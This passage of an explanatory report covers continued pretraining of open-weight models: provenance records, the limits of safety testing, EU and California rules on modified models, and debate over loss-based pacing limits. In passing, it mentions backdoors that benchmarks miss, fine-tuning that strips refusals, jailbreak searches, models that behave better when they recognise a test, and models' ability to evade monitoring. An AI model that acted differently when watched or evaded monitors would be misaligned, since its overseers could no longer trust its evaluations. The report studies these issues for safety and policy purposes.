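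Even when a developer names the parent model, it may be unclear which checkpoint was used. Moonshot publicly released only the post-trained version of Kimi K2.5, but Cursor, as a partner, may have received an earlier one. Composer 2 could have lost Kimi's refusals only if it started from the post-trained version. Sources can also describe a parent differently. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5* model card lists Kimi-K2-Base as the parent, while Moonshot's report refers to a "near-end" checkpoint of Kimi K2. These may or may not be the same weights.

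A useful record would contain:

| Entry | Why a later developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint, with a cryptographic hash of its files | To identify the exact weights |
| Whether the parent was a base model or an assistant, and its final learning rate | To judge what the run could erase |
| Sources, amounts and order of the new data, with the replay share | To trace new flaws and plan future replay |
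| Models that wrote any of the training text | To look for traits passed on through their answers |
| Merging and other direct edits to the weights | To know what share of the old weights remains |
| Post-training data and system prompt | To know where the refusals come from |
| Every safety result, with its checkpoint, grader and settings | To decide which results still apply |

The entry for models that wrote training text is easy to overlook. Moonshot post-trained Kimi K2.5 on answers from Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and unnamed in-house models, so its ancestry includes more than one checkpoint. A hash proves that two files are identical, but the accuracy of the rest of the record depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge of their own data.

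### What testing cannot exclude

When a test finds no failures in n random prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,056 prompts, that is 0.28%, so a service that receives a million similar requests could give up to about 2,800 harmful answers. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which every ordinary benchmark can miss.

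A fixed list of jailbreaks also becomes outdated as attackers adapt. OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work on GPT-5.6 across many requests, and it continues the search after release. Most companies that extend an open-weight model can't match that. Rerunning the parent model's list shows whether known attacks have become more effective, but the continued model may have weaknesses that its parent never had.

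Failing to draw out a dangerous capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because better prompts, tools or a little fine-tuning might succeed. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. More prompts of the same kind won't fix either problem. Developers who release the weights have particular reason for caution, because they can't withdraw the copies if someone later finds a failure the tests missed.

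## When do laws and company policies treat the result as a new model?

In the European Union, whether the result counts as a new model depends mainly on who did the further training. A company that extends another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. If a developer extends its own model, the law still treats it as the same model, however long the new run lasts. California sets no such threshold, but it requires the developer of a very large model to publish a new report when releasing a substantially modified version. These classifications determine who must document the model, test it and report its risks.

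### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops it and offers it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

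The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses compute:

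C_added > ⅓ C_original

If the model stays the same size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens, so a company extending it would cross the threshold after about 2 trillion more, ten times as many as Thomson used for continued pretraining. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

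Compute is a poor guide to changes in safety, though. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it comply with most harmful requests, and this took a tiny fraction of the original compute. The general wording about systemic risk might still cover such a case, but a company that checks only the fraction of compute used would conclude it had no new duties.

### When the original compute is unknown

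Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the fraction with a fixed amount:

| Original model | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Compute known or estimable | One third of the original compute |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ operations |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3×10²² operations |

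Each fixed amount is a third of the compute threshold at which a model normally enters that class. Most models in a class used more compute than the threshold, so the fallback is usually stricter than the test it replaces.

Thomson's continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens would exceed a third of the original compute only if Qwen 3.5 had trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens, which is very unlikely. But if Thomson Reuters couldn't estimate Qwen's compute, and Qwen isn't in the systemic-risk class, the fallback limit would apply. The usual formula gives about 2×10²² operations for the continued pretraining, which is below that limit, but the Thomson team's own estimate of 2.5×10²³ is more than seven times the limit. The two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, while the Commission accepts a 30% error. A base-model developer that keeps its compute secret could therefore leave its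 customers with legal duties they wouldn't otherwise have.

### One provider, one lifecycle

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model from the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including changes made after release. The law firm Orrick (2025), in *EU Commission*, points out that the compute test for new models applies only to downstream companies.

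Kimi K2.5 illustrates the asymmetry. Moonshot made it by roughly doubling Kimi K2's pretraining. Because Moonshot did both halves, they would apparently count as stages of one model under the guidelines. If another company had done the second half, it would have used about as much compute as the original pretraining, roughly three times the one-third limit, and become the provider of a new model.

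The original developer must still keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Compute is added up across training stages, so a developer whose later training takes the total past 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it can foresee passing that threshold.

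Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to evaluate systemic-risk models throughout their lifecycle. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must complete the full risk process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

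Signatories need not publish summaries of their safety framework and model report if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a second exemption, from independent external evaluation, for a model "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The test for being "similarly safe" includes comparable benchmark performance.

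Benchmarks are a weak basis for such an exemption after continued pretraining. They did not reveal the backdoor in Pythia, and two OLMo versions with similar scores differed in how they later lost their refusals. A company claiming this exemption for a continued model should at least compare the model with its parent on refusals, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities.

### Composer 2 and the missing name

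Composer 2, which Cursor launched without naming its base model, Kimi K2.5, could easily pass the one-third test. In the statement that Willison quotes, Moonshot credits Cursor with continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" through Fireworks AI's platform, but gives no compute figures. A Cursor executive reportedly said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, but that figure is second-hand and only approximate.

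If s is the base model's share of the total, the ratio that matters is

C_added / C_original = (1 − s) / s

If the original model accounts for 25% of the total compute (s = 0.25), as the executive said, Cursor added three times the original compute, which is nine times the limit. The added compute stays above the one-third limit as long as the original model's share is below 75%, so the result would hold even if the executive's figure were much too low.

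It is less certain which compute counts. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which the guidelines' annex on compute doesn't mention. But Cursor would fall below the limit only if less than a ninth of its added compute counted. So Cursor would probably be the provider of a new model, assuming that it offers Composer 2 in the EU and that a coding agent is general enough to qualify.

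When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, a company that starts from existing weights must also count the compute that went into them. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.8×10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold. If that was a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, the total was about 2.3×10²⁵, above the threshold. The total would exceed it if the base model's share were below about 58%. This rough calculation leaves out Kimi's post-training, and Cursor could try to show that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Still, continued training can move a model into the systemic-risk class even if its base model was never in it.

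Treating the result as a new model would make a large difference for the base model's flaws, because an ordinary modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it added. This rule is based on the assumption that the original developer has already documented the rest, but providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the technical documentation. They still have to publish a summary of their training data, which may reveal little about a backdoor or a political slant. If the original developer is exempt and the second company is an ordinary modifier, neither has a clear duty under these rules to find out whether such a flaw survived the second company's training. If the finished model poses systemic risk, its provider has to evaluate it regardless of where its weights came from, but only for dangers serious enough to count as systemic.

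The compute rules also require a developer that starts from another model's weights to count the compute used to train them, but a developer that trains on another model's answers, a method called distillation, doesn't have to count the compute used to train that model. Some traits can pass to a new model either way, so a low compute total is no evidence that the model has inherited none.

### California's SB 53

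California's SB 53 applies to a smaller group of developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or other modifications. A frontier developer is one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

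California law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Unlike the EU's one-third test, this applies to the original developer's own updates. The law seems to set no compute fraction for "substantially", so the developer must first decide whether an update qualifies. A long continued-pretraining run would very likely count. A short fine-tune that weakens refusals is less clear, since it could change the model's risks much more than its general abilities.

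Large developers have duties that apply whether or not a model counts as new. They must review their safety framework every year and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

At 2.3×10²⁵ operations, Composer 2 would have used less than a quarter of the compute needed to fall under SB 53. Another California law is more likely to apply. According to the digest at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers must already publish documentation about their training data whenever they release a generative AI system, or a "substantial modification" of one, to Californians. The documentation gives the public some information about the new data, but this law doesn't require safety tests.

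The 10²⁶ threshold may miss some very capable models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in a single training run. The law's total can cover more than one run, so his statement doesn't show which Claude models fall below the threshold. But developers are using compute more efficiently, so the same amount produces a more capable model every year.

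### Would base-model loss be a better trigger?

Companies also set their own rules for when to test again. OpenAI reused o1's dangerous-capability results for a later checkpoint partly because the base model was the same, but it evaluated o3 separately. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the o3 and o4-mini results under a new version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The group concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

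OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward a more ambitious idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argued that developers should compare the losses of their base models and use them to inform shared safety standards. His central proposal, quoted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

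OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on unseen text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit based on compute could miss much of this acceleration if it came from more efficient training. A limit based on loss would also treat a continued model the same as one trained from scratch, even if nobody knew how much compute had gone into the inherited weights.

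Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that base-model loss is measured before reinforcement learning and so misses everything that stage adds. The figures below come from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

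| Model | Base-model loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002, about a month's progress at the old rate, but by 22 points in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. The scores come from an internal index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, the internal index relies mostly on private benchmarks and isn't comparable with Epoch's public scores, so outsiders can't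 check the exact gaps.

The example also shows why reusing safety tests can be risky. If o3 and GPT-4o came from the same pretraining run, the EU's guidelines would treat them as one model, even though models with a similar or even identical base can have different capabilities.

According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could manipulate the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could still be very capable but would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. An auditor would spot that immediately, but a new tokenizer or training objective could distort the measure less obviously.

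The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could keep improving their pretraining methods without using them, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit.

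These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. Larsen and colleagues note that he acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. They support the proposal despite these faults because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time. Kaplan wants developers to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two positions are fairly compatible, and a limit that included Kaplan's measures would cover o3 as well as GPT-4.5.

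The choice of test text is a more basic difficulty for continued pretraining. If a limit were measured with the Pile, the model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on German would have looked less capable after that training, even though it had learned a new language. OpenAI's measure uses the company's own code as test text, so a model could learn a lot of biology during a long continued pretraining run without getting any closer to a limit based on that measure.

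A shared test set covering many subjects would help, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily. But tokenizers also differ between and even within model families. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. And if a company continues pretraining from a finished assistant, as Thomson Reuters did, the loss no longer measures pretraining alone.
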